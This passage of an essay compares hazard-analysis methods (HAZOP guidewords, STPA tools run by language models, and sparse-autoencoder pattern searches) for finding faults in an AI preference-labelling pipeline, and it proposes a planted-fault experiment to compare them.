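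Long lists are also tiring. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, write that a team gets much less done in the afternoon after a morning session, and recommend working only half a day at a time. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, point out that the method gives a team several chances to find the same hazard under different guidewords. But the repetition can bore people into proposing fewer causes. If the household team always worked through its grid in the same order, the last columns, labelling and pooling, would get the least attention.

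A full worksheet does not prove that a team searched carefully. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators and found that some recorded an entry for every guideword, even where the team had found no hazard. Full records let an outsider check the work, but they saw no simple link between how much a team writes down and how well it searches. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, a summary of a 2015 critique, warns that the method's apparent structure can give a "deceptive sense of security".

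The result also depends on who takes part. Rushton and colleagues consider the skill of the leader and team critical, because some guidewords are so broad that they are hard to cover fully. AS WELL AS is surely that broad when applied to preference labels. A team made up only of engineers might never ask what raters do when two answers are both too long to read, but someone who has worked as a rater could tell them.

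Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with records of past failures, but most analysts seem to use only one method. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method.

### The case for using a list anyway

Even an incomplete list can work better than memory alone. The best evidence for this in the Danish study comes from a change the team made partway through. Its first HAZOP, of a reactor, used a list of disturbances but left the causes to the team. For the distillation unit, the team added printed lists of common causes and remedies. On the equipment the two designs shared, it recorded 9 disturbances without the cause list and 19 with it, and the number of changes rose from 2 to 12. Taylor and colleagues observed that the list stimulated ideas, especially late in a long series of sessions,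 when imagination and patience ran low.

The comparison was uncontrolled. In the second analysis, the team had more practice, had already studied similar equipment, and spent longer on each part. Both analyses were HAZOPs, so the result supports adding a list of causes to a HAZOP rather than replacing free discussion with guidewords. A developer could do the same by printing known causes, such as payment per pair, beside the guidewords and leaving space for others.

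In a study published in 2023, Rismani and a different group of colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about adopting FMEA and STPA. The practitioners thought the methods could give useful structure to work on social and ethical risks, but would be difficult to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning development. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) draw on this kind of research in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where they identify time, paperwork and a lack of safety expertise as the main obstacles. They propose having language models do much of the analysis.

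### Language models as analysts

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse the hazards of an app that recommends hiking trails. It helped them identify 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses those people might suffer and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of them, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. The example shows that a model can suggest hazards cheaply, but measuring what share it found would require an independent list of the app's hazards.

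Many generated entries may also be wrong. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two evaluations in which about half or fewer of a model's STPA outputs were correct. Those models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. Pasman and Rogers report that experts judged only 10–30% of the scenarios from one older, rule-based HAZOP program to be correct and useful, although developers of other programs claimed much better results. They add that nobody had organised a common test of such programs.

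In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model carry out a HAZOP of a portable water-production system and asked experts to review its coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Accuracy is easier to judge from a worksheet than coverage, because the reviewer can check each row for accuracy but has to think of missing rows to judge coverage. A long, fluent list may make that harder. It would be safer for the experts to write their own list before seeing the model's.

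A program can at least prevent a model from skipping combinations. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of a controller, one of its actions and one of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. For the household company's data manager, the action "release a batch of labels" would produce four slots.

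The tool guarantees complete coverage only of the controllers and actions that the model listed in an earlier, free-form step. If the model left out the product manager, who decides how much weight user votes get, the program would create no slots for that decision. A filled slot can also be wrong. The tool checks the text for faults such as vague wording, overconfidence and missing links, but a row could pass these checks and still wrongly claim that raters had seen the links in an answer.

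Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design to see whether the models would arrive at the 29 principles that govern it. Two strong models together recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The program created the slots in the same way for both pairs, so the difference came from what the models wrote in them. These scores measure wording more than understanding, because a program counted a principle as recovered if certain phrases appeared in the text. When a language model judged whether each principle had been recovered, it agreed only modestly with the phrase matching (a kappa of 0.39).

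The tool also shows how hard it is to measure repeatability. An early version compared different models' analyses by the identifiers they used, and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues switched to comparing the words in each entry. Comparing entries by meaning raised the match rates by a further 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Whether two analysts appear to agree can thus depend on the matching rule, much as the warfarin researchers found when they compared lists by hand.

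Running one model twice is no substitute for a second team, because both runs may overlook the same faults. Their findings would then overlap heavily, and the capture-recapture formula would give too low an estimate of the faults still to be found.

### Searching the finished data for patterns

Guidewords and language models both start from a description of the pipeline, while another approach searches the labels for patterns that nobody thought to specify. Sharma and colleagues chose the 23 features in their regression themselves, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, learns a small set of recurring differences between paired answers. A language model then describes each difference in words, and a statistical analysis estimates how strongly that difference predicts people's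 choices.

Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an ordinary preference model could predict. The search found that LMArena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. It also measured this tendency, which a HAZOP team might have guessed.

Pattern searches can also produce false findings and miss rare patterns. If an analyst tests 200 patterns that have no real effect, about ten will look significant at the usual 5% level, so the analyst needs to confirm any finding on labels kept out of the search. If answers with a certain kind of medical warning appear in only 180 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and a 55–45 preference against the warning could easily be chance. A guideword team can consider the same fault before the company collects any labels.

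The two approaches would probably do well on different faults:

| Fault | Guideword analysis of the pipeline | Pattern search in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters like answers that begin by restating the question | Covers it under AS WELL AS, but the team may never think of it | Likely to find it if it is common |
| The guide doesn't say whether accuracy or tone comes first | Can find it by reading the guide | Shows mixed choices, but not the reason |
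| Raters saw the answers without their links | Can find it by comparing the tool with the app | Shows no preference for good links, which looks like indifference |
| Hardly any users in the prompts are mistaken | Can find it by examining the prompts | Has too few cases to show how raters treat mistaken users |
| The app stores the rejected answer as the winner | Can find it by tracing a vote | Shows users wanting the opposite of what raters want, if the file records the source |
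| One source model is more sycophantic, but few pairs show it | Finds it only if someone lists the source as a property | May well miss it; a test of the source models would not |

These entries are judgements about what each approach could find, not test results. A pattern can be called a fault only after someone has compared it with the intent.

### A fair comparison

The faults listed by Casper and colleagues were already public when the household team filled in its grid, so planted faults would make a fairer test. An outsider who doesn't know which methods are being tested could build several copies of a small pipeline, each with documents, software and labels. Most copies should contain about 20 hidden faults each, some familiar, such as a bias towards longer answers, and some new. One or two copies should have no planted faults, to show how often each method raises a false alarm.

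Separate teams would then examine the pipelines with guidewords, with a checklist of known faults, or with neither. The comparison would also include a language model with a slot for every cell, a pattern search, and a combination of methods. All the human teams should have the same documents, the same number of hours, and similar experience. The pattern search needs finished labels, so its cost should include collecting them and replacing any that are unusable.

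Judges who don't know which method produced a report would score it by rules written in advance. To count as finding a bias towards length, the report would have to name length and propose a check, which the judges could run on the data to see whether it reveals the fault. A statement such as "The label may record something as well as helpfulness" should not count.

Taylor and colleagues suggest scoring each method by the share of the faults it finds, counted equally or weighted by the harm they would do. They also suggest measuring what they call discrimination, the share of the reported faults that turn out to be real. Without this second measure, a language model could get the top score by listing 1,000 possibilities and leaving a person to sort them. Judges should investigate each unexpected report before calling it a false alarm, because the pipeline may have real faults that nobody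 planted.

The test would need far more teams than the hospital studies had. Suppose teams using free discussion find 40% of the faults on average, teams using guidewords find 55%, and results within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 16 teams for each method, or about 160 people in teams of five.
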